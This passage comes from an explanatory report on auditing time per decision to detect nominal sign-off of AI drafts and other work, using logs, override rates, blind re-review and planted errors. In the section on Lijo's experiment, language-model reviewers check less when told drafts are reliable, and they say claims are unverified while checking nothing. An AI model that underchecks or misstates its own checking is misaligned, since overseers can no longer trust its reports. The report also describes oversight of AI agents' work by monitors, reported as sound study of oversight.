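In another Medicare audit, the HHS Office of Inspector General did examine the records behind high billing. It looked at optometrists who billed for moderately to highly complex follow-up visits in nursing facilities. Medicare paid 200 optometrists $4.7 million for such visits from 2021 to 2023, and 15 of them received 72% of it. Those 15 averaged about $226,000 each, compared with about $7,000 for the others.

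The auditors sampled 225 patients of those 15 optometrists. Every patient had at least one claim that broke Medicare's documentation or coding rules, as did all 399 services billed at the highest level. The auditors had selected the optometrists by how much Medicare paid for one narrow type of service, so a misused quantity box could not have caused them to be flagged.

Even this result has two limits. A claim can fail because of inadequate notes even if the optometrist did examine the patient. The auditors also looked only at the top 15 optometrists. If the other 185 would have failed just as often, high billing showed where most of the money went but did not help identify who was breaking the rules.

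## Legitimate causes of a sudden jump

A supervisor can often narrow down the cause of a jump in output before re-examining any decisions, because most innocent causes also change other figures. Overtime raises the hours worked, and a new rule changes everyone's output on the same day. If one reviewer's output jumps while their hours, tools and type of work stay the same, nominal review becomes more likely.

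| Cause | How it produces the jump | What else should change | What separates it from nominal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier case mix | Easy items take less time | The share of easy items rises, and colleagues may get more hard ones | Time on items of the same difficulty stays the same |
| Better tools or AI drafts | Reviewers write, search and correct less | Output rises when each person gets the tool, and overrides fall | Signed items contain no more errors than before |
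| Automatic pre-screening | Software removes slow or faulty items first | Fewer items reach people, and overrides fall | Reviewers slow down again when they get unscreened items |
| Batch decisions | One judgment covers many near-identical items | Approvals come in bursts | The reviewer opened the shared material and treated odd items separately |
| Learning and specialisation | Familiar work goes faster | Speed rises gradually and levels off, and later corrections fall or hold steady | The reviewer slows down on unfamiliar items |
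| Backlog drives and overtime | People spend more hours reviewing | Hours rise across the team, and output falls back afterwards | Output per hour of reviewing stays the same |
| Several people's work under one name | The system credits one person with colleagues' work | Colleagues' counts fall, and login sessions overlap | Each person's own share fits their hours, and the rules allow sharing |
| Reading before the clock starts | The log times only the signing | Time per decision falls, but the weekly count does not rise | The reviewer opened or downloaded the files earlier |
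| Changed rules | Each item needs fewer steps | Everyone speeds up on the same date, on the affected items only | Reviewers still complete the remaining steps |
| Changed logging | Software counts or times the work differently | Everyone's figures jump after an update, but hours and queues do not change | A separate count, such as letters sent, shows no jump |

It is usually quickest to check when a change such as a new tool took effect and whether colleagues' output jumped too. Suppose a department gives half its reviewers a drafting tool in March and the rest in June. If each group's output jumps in the month it gets the tool, the tool is almost certainly the cause. But output may have risen because reviewers with the tool stopped reading the drafts, so the timing doesn't show that their review is still real. Corrections made after sign-off take longer to appear, and they reveal nominal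 review only if the drafts contain errors that somebody eventually finds.

### Adjusting for case mix

Suppose a reviewer has 360 minutes a day for reviews, and hard items take 15 minutes and easy ones 3. When half the items are hard, the average item takes 9 minutes, so the supervisor expects 40 a day. If output then rises to 70, a smaller share of hard items could explain the increase, depending on how far that share has fallen.

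| Share of hard items | Average minutes per item | Expected items a day | Actual output (70) divided by expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.0 | 40 | 1.75 |
| 40% | 7.8 | 46 | 1.52 |
| 18% | 5.2 | 70 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 86 | 0.82 |

If hard items fell to 10% of the mix, the reviewer could have signed about 86 items a day at their old pace, so the change in mix is enough to explain the jump. If hard items fell only to 40%, the 70 items signed per day are about 1.5 times what the reviewer could have signed at that pace. Those 28 hard and 42 easy items would have taken 546 minutes, 186 more than the reviewer had.

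That gap still doesn't prove that anything went unread. If the reviewer spent 3 minutes on each easy item as before, 8.4 minutes remained for each hard one. The 15 minutes was an average, so the floor time may be well below 8.4 minutes.

The adjustment also depends on who decides which items are hard. A reviewer who skims a difficult file may well label it easy, so the supervisor should judge difficulty by something recorded before the review, such as the type of case or the number of pages.

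Reviewers may also choose the easy items themselves. *Discretionary Task Ordering*, a 2018 paper on 2.4 million radiological diagnoses, found that doctors prioritized similar tasks and those they expected to finish quickly. They did this more as they gained experience. A reviewer who works this way can finish many items in the morning and few in the afternoon, or leave the hard items to colleagues. A supervisor can detect this by comparing whole weeks and checking whether hard items are waiting longer.

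### Batches of similar items

Whether grouping similar tasks explains a jump may depend on who groups them. According to *Discretionary Task Ordering*, doctors worked faster when similar tasks happened to arrive together, but lost productivity when they grouped the tasks themselves. A manager who starts sorting the queue by type could therefore cause a real rise in output, while a reviewer who sorts their own queue probably won't gain as much.

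People also speed up within a batch. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2.9 million mammogram readings by 148 radiologists in Norway's screening programme. The median reading took 35 seconds at the 10th position in a batch, 27 at the 60th and 23 at the 150th. The pace was therefore 52% faster at the 150th mammogram than at the 10th, although people were doing the same job on the same day.

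The radiologists also marked fewer mammograms as suspicious as the batch went on. They were clearly still looking, even though a supervisor would expect shorter times and fewer objections from nominal review. They caught an estimated 88.6% of cancers at the 10th position and 85.9% at the 150th, and could not have come close to that without looking.

The small decline still matters in a programme that screens hundreds of thousands of women. Faster reading explained only an estimated 17% of the fall in correctly marked cancers, so slowing the radiologists down might not have prevented most of it. The percentages leave out cancers that both readers missed, so the true detection rates were lower.

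British evidence is more reassuring about shorter batches. Applied Radiology's *U.K. Study* describes an analysis of more than 1.2 million mammograms in which readers recalled fewer women for further tests as they worked through batches of up to 60 cases, but the cancer detection rate did not change.

### Learning and specialisation

In *Prostate MRI learning curves*, Stegarescu, Burian and colleagues (2025) gave 14 trainees 200 prostate scans each to interpret, with immediate feedback on every answer. By the end, radiology trainees took 174 seconds less per scan and urology trainees 216 seconds less. More than half of the saving came in the first 50 scans. Over those 50 scans, agreement with experts on which scans looked suspicious rose by 24 percentage points among radiology trainees and 30 among urology trainees. Agreement levelled off after about 70 scans.

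Learning therefore improved both speed and accuracy, while a reviewer who stops reading gains only speed. The two are easy to tell apart in training, where someone already knows the right answers, but much harder to tell apart in ordinary work.

Whether learning can explain a jump also depends on the jump's size and timing. In *Learning curves in radiological reporting of whole-body MRI in plasma cell disease*, trainees halved their reading times by about the 26th patient but still took 31 minutes, compared with 4.5 minutes for an experienced radiologist. Beginners therefore have plenty of room to speed up. In *Feasibility of a standardized ultrasound examination in patients with rheumatoid arthritis*, doctors' examination times fell by only about 10% per hundred working days, while their scores rose slightly. At that rate, a reviewer would go from 40 items a day to about 44 in five months.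 Learning can't explain why someone with years of experience in the same work goes from 40 to 70 in a week.

Reviewers' output can jump suddenly when a manager reassigns work so that each reviewer specialises. *A Matter of Balance* examined 5,711 software maintenance tasks by 88 people and found that specialising made them more productive. If specialisation caused the jump, each reviewer should have a narrower range of items from the date of the reassignment.

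### Pre-screening, new rules and backlog drives

Automatic screening can speed up a reviewer or slow them down, depending on what it removes. If software returns incomplete applications before a person sees them, the rest take less time to review and fewer are rejected. If it approves the easy items, as Meta's RADAR does, the rest take longer.

Screening can also make review look faster overall even if no one reads faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied one company where the share of code changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Late in the study, the company began approving some changes automatically, which shortened the wait for human review on many others. The remaining human review also became less thorough, so a legitimate cause for the speedup did not rule out a loss of scrutiny.

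A jump in output can have many causes at once, as in Britain's asylum system. In December 2022 the prime minister promised to clear a backlog of older claims within a year, double the number of decision-makers and triple their productivity. By November 2023 the backlog had fallen 82% from its June 2022 level, according to the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of asylum casework* (2024).

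Several changes made decisions faster. The Home Office, the ministry responsible, grouped claims from five nationalities with success rates of at least 95%. It replaced many interviews with a questionnaire and trained some new staff only to interview and others only to decide. It also brought in people from other departments for straightforward claims, leaving its own decision-makers with the complex ones. An experienced decision-maker's output could therefore have fallen while the department's total rose.

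Counting withdrawn claims as decisions also raised the Home Office's total. These claims made up 22% of all decisions from June 2022, so the total was 28% higher than the number of claims that staff had granted or refused. Meanwhile, the queue of newer claims grew to 91,000, so anyone who judged productivity by the older queue alone would have overstated the improvement.

These causes could all explain higher output, but they don't show that the decisions were sound. The Home Office cut back routine quality checks during the drive, and only one of the withdrawals went through formal quality assurance. *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026), a follow-up by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, found that the main decision-making units had missed their quality targets for more than two years. The causes it listed included productivity targets, rushed recruitment and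 shortened training. The immigration-law website EIN quotes the National Audit Office's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025) as reporting significant or fail errors in 42% of sampled decisions in the year to May 2025.

Badly trained staff could have produced that poor result even after reading every file. The drive may not have caused all the errors, because inspectors had already found problems with the quality of decisions in 2021.

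### Whose work the log counts, and when

Medicare lets doctors bill under their own names for some services that their staff perform under supervision. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Prevalence and Qualifications of Nonphysicians Who Performed Medicare Physician Services* (2009) examined a random sample of days on which Medicare had allowed more than 24 hours of services for one doctor. The doctors reported that other people had performed about half of the services.

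Shared work therefore explained much of the impossible total, but the auditors also found that staff without suitable qualifications had performed 21% of the services that the doctors had not performed themselves. A supervisor who finds several people working under one name should still ask whether they were allowed to do the work. If the signature promises that the signer personally examined each item, sharing it is not an innocent explanation, as with Rajashakher Reddy, whose assistants worked under his name.

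Logs can also fail to show when reviewing happened. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) measured how long 13 scientists spent writing a climate report with an AI assistant. The recorded total of 46 hours and 33 minutes may exclude work outside the tool, such as offline proofreading. Similarly, a manager who reads 20 applications on a train and approves them at the office may appear to spend seconds on each. The manager's weekly output stays the same, so the supervisor should look for earlier downloads or notes.

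A software update can change the recorded time without any change in behaviour, for example by changing how long a user can be inactive before the software stops counting. The climate study's assistant stopped counting after 15 minutes of inactivity. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* reports that some studies use a five-second cut-off from the software company Epic. If a reviewer reads a page for a minute without touching the mouse, the longer cut-off would count the whole minute, while the shorter one might count only five seconds, a fall of 92%. The same review found that only 34 of 58 studies of active use explained how they had defined it.

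Timestamps can be too coarse or wrong. *Multiperspective Conformance Analysis of Central Venous Catheter Installation Procedure* (2019) used a log of students practising a medical procedure. The log recorded times only to the minute, and a likely typing error added an hour between two steps. If a log omits seconds, a 50-second review has a one-in-six chance of starting and ending within the same minute, so that it appears to take no time.

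Even a good log is more reliable for averages than for single decisions. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared log times with those that observers recorded at 101 clinic visits. The median differences were under half a minute, but for most events their standard deviation was between one and three minutes. Errors that large matter little across thousands of visits, but they make it risky to accuse someone over a single 30-second approval.

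### When a useful tool also discourages checking

A good AI tool can make honest review faster and more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 66 law students, who checked whether claims met the legal requirements in debt cases where the defendant had not responded. Students who received AI recommendations with links to the relevant passages spent 25.9% less time on each requirement than students without the tool, and their accuracy was 6.0% higher.

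A saving of that size would let a reviewer go from 40 items a day to 54. If output rose to 70 instead, the supervisor would still have to explain the 16 items a day that the tool doesn't account for.

Students using the same tool caught most of its mistakes, but some accepted wrong recommendations on questions that students without it had answered correctly. Accuracy still rose overall because the tool's correct recommendations helped more often than its wrong ones hurt. The faster work therefore included both better review and misplaced trust in the tool.

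A good draft doesn't always save time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three doctors changed only about 8% of AI-written reports but did not report a significant time saving, because they still had to verify everything. By contrast, participants looking for faults in AI systems in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unedited. One said they "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it", but the other unedited reports may have been careful approvals of good drafts.

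*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of two analysts who receive the same AI draft containing two wrong figures. One checks it against the source documents, corrects both figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. Writing the document by hand would have taken 90 minutes, so both seem to have saved a lot of time.

In that example, the careless analyst takes less time, but Lijo's mathematical model shows why that won't always be true. Reviewers in the model choose how long to check by weighing their own time against the consequences of missing an error. Their choice depends on how often they believe the drafts are wrong, so a reviewer whose belief is justified can spend the same time checking as one whose belief is mistaken.

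Suppose 20% of drafts contain an error, an error takes an average of five minutes to find and ten to fix, and a missed error wastes ten hours. In the model, the best checking time is then 15.8 minutes, and two reviewers, Ana and Ben, both check for that long. Ana then gets a better tool, which makes errors in only 2% of drafts, so she sensibly cuts her checking to 4.3 minutes. Ben keeps the old tool but comes to believe that its error rate is also 2%, so he makes the same cut.

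| | Drafts with an error | Checking time | Drafts the reviewer corrects | Signed items with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers, before | 20% | 15.8 minutes | 19.2% | 0.85% |
| Ana, after | 2% | 4.3 minutes | 1.2% | 0.85% |
| Ben, after | 20% | 4.3 minutes | 11.5% | 8.5% |

Ana and Ben now spend the same time checking, but Ben lets through ten times as many errors. The override rate is also misleading, because Ana corrects far fewer drafts than Ben. Ben takes about a minute longer per item overall because he has more errors to fix. A supervisor who looked only at speed and overrides would probably suspect Ana. Someone has to count the errors left in the items each of them signed to tell the two apart.

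Lijo tested part of this with AI reviewers, which can't show how people would behave but let him control what the reviewer believed. The reviewer checked financial summaries, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When he told it the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures in each summary, and 22.5% of the summaries went out with an error. It corrected the error every time it looked up a figure that exposed it, so errors got through only because it checked less. But the reviewers usually checked everything or nothing, whereas the model predicts a gradual change.

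An unchanged pace can also hide an improvement in review. Research attorneys at the Los Angeles court that inspired the law students' task spend about four minutes on each case, while the files in the study averaged 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues found major defects in 4% of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. If the attorneys used a good tool to check more of each file in the same four minutes, their review would improve.

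Drafts may eventually contain so few errors that checking them is no longer worthwhile. With the costs in the example above, that happens when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. A reviewer who stops reading then may be making a sensible economic choice, but the review is still nominal. An organisation that wants to save this time should change what the signature certifies. It would also need good evidence that the error rate is that low. By Lijo's calculation, 352 consecutive checked drafts without an error would establish this with 95% confidence.

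## Checks that confirm or clear a suspicion

A supervisor who has flagged a reviewer can choose from five follow-up checks, and it makes sense to run them in order of effort. The easiest is to confirm, usually from existing records, that the software counted the items correctly and that the case mix did not change. In Matsumoto's re-run of the Medicare test, correcting the counts alone removed 42% of the flags. This check can clear a reviewer but can't confirm nominal review, because a correct count and an unchanged case mix don't explain why the reviewer got faster.

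### Whether the reviewer opened the material

If the jump is real, the supervisor can use the access log to count how many items in a sample the reviewer signed without opening the files that the sign-off requires, such as the scan behind a radiology report. This comparison produced the clearest evidence against Rajashakher Reddy.

A log showing that a reviewer never opened a file is much stronger evidence of nominal sign-off than an opened file is of real review, because a reviewer can open a file and ignore it. But the log can miss real reading, since the approval screen may already display the key page or the reviewer may have read a printed copy. Asking a colleague to review a few items properly can help check whether the log captures real reviews. If it records nothing for them, blank entries for the flagged reviewer don't show that the files went unread.

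Lijo's October 2026 experiment shows how informative a record of what reviewers looked up can be, although his reviewers were language models (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5), not people. They checked summaries of nine financial figures with a tool that displayed one line of a company's accounts at a time, so the log included every line they looked up. The main comparison included 36 summaries with a wrong figure. In 20 of them, the model looked up a line that exposed the error, and it corrected the figure every time. In the other 16, it never looked up such a line, and the error got through.

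The model's statements about trust were a poor guide to whether it checked anything. When Lijo told it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, in 26 of 40 reviews it called the record unverified and then checked nothing. The amount of checking was only a partial guide to whether it caught errors. When Lijo fixed the number of lookups, the model caught 32% of errors with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine, which covered every line. A supervisor who knew only how long a review had taken could not have told whether the model had checked the line with the error.

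People are unlikely to be so consistent. A radiologist can look straight at a tumour and not notice it. The log is therefore better evidence that a human reviewer had no chance of catching an error than that they would have caught it.

### Overrides compared with known errors

A supervisor who knows how often drafts contain errors can estimate how many a careful reviewer should change. If 5% of drafts contain an error and careful reviewers catch 80% of those errors, a careful reviewer who signs 400 drafts should change about 16, and has about a 1 in 12 million chance of changing none. But if only 1% of drafts contain an error, a careful reviewer who signs 100 would change none 45% of the time.

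The error rate has to come from a source other than the flagged reviewer, such as an earlier audit, because the reviewer's own record doesn't show the errors they missed. The supervisor should also use a rate for the same kind of draft and the same version of the tool.

A low override rate should prompt a request for other evidence. In guidance summarised by the privacy law blog Data Protection Report (2019), the ICO wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs.

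A normal override rate can also mislead. Someone who changes 4% of drafts at random would alter the expected 16 out of 400, but on average fewer than one of those 16 would have contained an error. A more useful check is whether the reviewer changes wrong drafts more often than right ones.

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study this in real decisions. Call workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, with help from a tool that scores each case's risk from 1 to 20. After the county introduced the tool in 2016, the fault made it display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

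Workers treated cases with the same displayed score differently, which they would not have done if they had simply followed the display. Among cases displayed as 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those with a higher true score for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. The tool also marked some cases for mandatory investigation, which workers could refuse only with a supervisor's approval. They still refused 34% of these, and 43% of those that the tool had marked by mistake.

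This is good evidence of real review, because the workers must have used information other than the score. They were much better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high, except among the riskiest cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could still consult the original records and had done the job without the tool, so new staff might not do as well.

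### Re-reviewing a blind random sample

Few organisations will have such a convenient fault to study, so they usually need to have signed work examined again. In a blind re-review, a second person examines a random sample of signed items without knowing who signed them or what that person decided. The sample should include the flagged reviewer's work from before and after the jump, along with colleagues' work.

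These comparisons matter because second reviewers also object to ordinary work. The Division of Quality, for example, objected to about one in six allowances by Social Security judges in general.

Re-reviewing signed items is the most direct way to learn whether decisions got worse, and it lets the organisation correct the errors it finds. It is weaker evidence of whether anyone read the files, especially when few drafts contain errors. Suppose 5% of drafts contain an error, a careful reviewer catches 80% of errors, and a nominal one catches 5% by luck. In a sample of 200 signed items, the careful reviewer would miss about 2 errors and the nominal one 9 or 10, which is usually enough to tell them apart. If only 1% of drafts contain an error, those numbers fall to 0.4 and 1.9 on average, and the nominal reviewer's sample would contain no errors about 15% of the time.

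The second reviewer can also miss what the first one missed, especially if both have the same training or see the same AI suggestion. The supervisor can hide the suggestion from the second reviewer, but this slows the work. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, UK draft guidance expects every decision to have its own review, and a clean sample can't show that this happened.

### Seeded errors

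When real errors are rare, a supervisor can insert known mistakes into a few drafts, record which ones the reviewer catches, and withdraw any missed ones before they take effect. The ICO suggests a version it calls mystery shopping, in which the organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information.

Suppose a supervisor plants ten errors, expecting a real reviewer to catch 80% and a nominal one 5%, and the flagged reviewer catches two. If the chance of catching each error is p, the chance of catching exactly two is 45 × p² × (1 − p)⁸, where 45 is the number of ways to pick two errors from ten. That is 7.5% for a nominal reviewer and 0.0074% for a real one, so the result is about 1,000 times as likely if the review is nominal. The throughput flag in the earlier example was only 14 times as likely.

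After that flag, the odds that the reviewer was nominal were 14 to 19, a probability of 42%. Multiplying those odds by the exact ratio, 1,012, gives about 750 to 1. Even without the flag, the result would raise the odds from 1 to 19 to about 53 to 1.

This conclusion depends heavily on how many errors a real reviewer catches. In the table, the nominal rate stays at 5% and the result stays at two out of ten.

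| Errors a real reviewer catches | Chance that a real reviewer catches exactly two | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the flagged reviewer is nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.007% | 1,012 | 99.9% |
| 60% | 1.1% | 7.0 | 84% |
| 40% | 12% | 0.62 | 31% |

If real reviewers catch only 40% of errors, the same result slightly favours the reviewer, and the probability falls from 42% to 31%. A fixed pass mark would be dangerous for the same reason. Failing everyone who catches four or fewer errors would wrongly fail 63% of real reviewers who catch 40% of errors, compared with 0.6% of those who catch 80%.

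Catch rates vary a lot with the kind of error. *For the record*, a review of research on machine-drafted clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. In Lijo's experiment, the model caught 89% of wrong figures copied from another company, which left a visible duplicate in the summary, but only 44% to 67% of other kinds.

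The supervisor therefore needs to measure the rate instead of guessing it, by giving the same planted errors to several trusted colleagues who have enough time to read. The errors should also vary. If eight of the ten break a rule that the reviewer never learned, missing all eight shows a gap in training, and the calculation above would wrongly count the misses as eight separate pieces of evidence.

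If reviewers can recognise the planted errors, a good score no longer clears anyone. Suppose nominal reviewers learn to spot 60% of them at a glance, while real reviewers still catch 80%. Catching eight out of ten is only 2.5 times as likely from a real reviewer as from a nominal one. Catching only two is still strong evidence of nominal review, because it is 144 times as likely from a nominal reviewer as from a real one.

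### False threat images at airports

Airports have long used seeded errors. Many use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if they suspect a threat, and the system immediately shows whether the software had added it.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed almost 1.2 million false images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' scores on these images with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners caught the item in 79% of the tests. A screener whose score on the false images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of catching the item, roughly the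 difference between catching 79% and 85%.

Screeners' scores on the false images therefore reflected a real ability to detect threats, though screeners caught a larger share of the false images than of the covert tests. Similarly, a reviewer who catches 90% of planted errors may not catch 90% of real ones.

Buser and colleagues found that a reasonably consistent score required about 100 false images per screener. The airport was trying to rank people who were all looking at the bags and whose scores differed little. Ten planted errors, as in the example, can be enough to separate someone who reads from someone who doesn't, but they are far too few to rank careful reviewers.

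The programme also had problems that an office would probably share. The average score rose to about 90% over the four years, which made it harder to tell screeners apart. They may have become more skilled or just more familiar with the images. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked screeners to rate such images, and Buser and colleagues report that about a third looked unrealistic. An organisation should replace planted errors regularly, starting with the ones that nearly everyone catches.

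Planting errors can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the displays contained a T, and people tend to miss rare targets. Adding extra displays with feedback, most of them containing a T, helped the students find more of the Ts in the original displays. The students also spent about 8% longer before deciding a display had no T.

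This side effect is useful but narrow. When students looked for two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. A reviewer who regularly sees planted arithmetic errors may get better at catching arithmetic errors but not at noticing a missing paragraph.

Planted errors can also be easier to catch than a machine's own. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes measuring this by dividing the share of the machine's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of independently planted errors that they miss. If a reviewer misses 50% of the machine's own errors but only 20% of planted ones, the ratio is 2.5, and a test with planted errors alone would make the reviewer look much better than they are. Finding the machine's own errors requires a re-review, so the two checks work best together.

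In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that AI developers plant flaws in AI agents' work and report how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. They cite as precedents airport screening and US clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose results the examiners already know. They caution that such tests probably overstate real performance, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. They found no published test of this kind on the human reviewers at these companies.

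### A proposed set of indicators

Ghanem's July 2026 paper on AI systems that write, defend and test software proposes seven conditions for effective human oversight, with indicators for each.

| Condition | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Competence | Share of planted errors that the reviewer catches without AI help |
| Time | Median review time compared with the time available; length of the queue |
| Information | Decision records with missing fields |
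| Judgment before seeing the AI's answer | Share of decisions where the reviewer recorded a view first; how often that view differed |
| Vigilance | Planted errors caught over time; override rate compared with the machine's measured error rate |
| Independence | Reporting lines and conflicts of interest |
| Power to stop the system | Time taken to stop it in practice drills |

Review time is only one item in this list. Ghanem requires the time available for a decision to exceed what a competent reviewer needs, rather than comparing review time with the reviewer's past speed, so this requirement is closer to the floor test than to the change test. The requirement to record a view first is also useful because it leaves evidence of independent judgment even when the reviewer ends up agreeing with the AI.

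Ghanem goes too far in concluding that anyone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. As the earlier example showed, a careful reviewer of 100 good drafts may easily have nothing to correct. The paper is also a conceptual proposal with no experiment, so nobody yet knows how well the indicators work together.

### Gaming the measures

Time per decision becomes less useful once reviewers know their supervisor watches it, because someone who signs without reading can leave each file open. A measure such as Meta's Eyeball Time would then rise even though nobody was reading more.

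Managers can cause the same problem by setting a minimum time, as The Radiology Group came close to doing when it asked for "more realistic" times. Suppose an employer requires at least two minutes for each letter. A reviewer who signs 200 letters a day unread can wait two minutes before each signature, and the log will show six hours and 40 minutes of review, enough to pass the floor test. An expert who can properly check a simple letter in 40 seconds has to wait another 80 seconds that they could better use on a hard one.

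Laboratory evidence also suggests that forcing people to wait does little for their attention. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which making people wait before responding did not stop them from missing rare targets. In other studies, an eye tracker showed people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at, but this neither made their searches more thorough nor reduced the number of rare targets they missed. These simple visual tasks are only a rough guide to reading documents, but they give no reason to expect a timer to restore review.

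If reviewers must spend a minimum time on each file, a supervisor should be suspicious when a large share of someone's decisions come a second or two after that minimum, for long and short files alike, because honest review times vary with the item. It is better to set no minimum and to use review time only to decide whose work to examine.

Reviewers can game the other checks too. They can open every file without reading it, make harmless wording changes to raise their override rate, or warn colleagues about planted errors. Ghanem recommends keeping planted errors secret and rotating them. A reviewer more or less has to do the review to catch varied and realistic errors consistently. Using several measures together also helps, because faking all of them at once is harder than faking one.

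### Fairness to the people monitored

In the earlier example of 200 reviewers, 58% of the flags were false alarms. An organisation that told managers about every flag would therefore cast suspicion mostly on careful reviewers. That suspicion could remain after a flag was cleared and affect the reviewer's pay or promotion.

Someone who understands the data but does not set the reviewer's pay or discipline them, such as a quality analyst, should see a flag first. After saving a copy of the logs, the analyst can check the counts and the case mix. If these do not explain the jump, the reviewer should then see the flag and the figures behind it, and have a chance to explain. The line manager should learn of the flag only if the later checks support it.

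There are two exceptions. If the suspected errors could seriously hurt someone, the organisation should immediately have a second person check the reviewer's new decisions before they take effect, which it can do without accusing anyone. If a whole team has sped up, the flag should go to someone above the team's manager, because the manager may have set the target that caused the speed-up.

Evidence about a reviewer should be stronger when the consequences are more serious. Buser and colleagues measure a score's reliability as the share of the differences between people that reflects real differences instead of chance. They cite a recommended minimum of 0.7 for a first indication, but at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the individual. At the airport, reaching 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 took an average of 125, 214 and 481 false images per screener, while the average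 screener saw only 345 in half a year.

Planting that many errors would be impractical in most offices. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, a reviewer who signs 40 items a day would meet ten planted errors in about nine working days, but meeting 100 would take more than 80. Organisations should therefore use small tests to look for a near-total absence of review, not to rank staff.

Reviewers should also know in advance what their signature certifies, what the software records and that some drafts may contain planted errors. The airport's screeners knew that the false images measured their performance, and their scores still predicted the results of the covert tests.

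Sometimes a reviewer falls short because the job is badly designed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four groups of three people who checked an AI system's grading of student tests, with 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clearer idea of their responsibilities and more contact with other reviewers. The study is small and did not measure accuracy, but it gives a supervisor good reason to ask what a reviewer thinks the task is before concluding that they neglected it.

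### A procedure for auditing time per decision

1. **Define the review.** Write down what the signature certifies and which files a reviewer must examine before signing.
2. **Set the floor time.** Time several competent reviewers on items with known errors, separately for easy and hard items. Use the shortest time in which any of them still catches the errors reliably.
3. **Test the workload first.** Multiply the number of items assigned by the floor time for each type. If the total exceeds the team's working hours, reduce the workload before investigating individuals.
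4. **Measure each item.** Record the time for individual decisions as well as the average, and compare each reviewer with their own baseline from a fixed period.
5. **Check the data behind each flag.** Save the logs, then look for counting errors, batch approvals, shared accounts, new tools and changes in case mix.
6. **Ask the reviewer.** Show them the figures and check their explanation against other records.
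7. **Look for evidence of review.** Find out whether they opened the required files, and whether they changed wrong drafts more often than right ones.
8. **Examine the decisions.** Have someone re-review a blind random sample from before and after the jump, with colleagues' work mixed in.
9. **Plant errors if doubt remains.** Use at least ten varied errors, measure how many trusted colleagues catch, and withdraw any that the reviewer misses.
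10. **Act on the cause.** If the review was real, remove the flag and update the baseline. If it was nominal, re-review the decisions already signed, starting with those that could do the most harm, and find out whether targets or workload encouraged the reviewer to stop reading.
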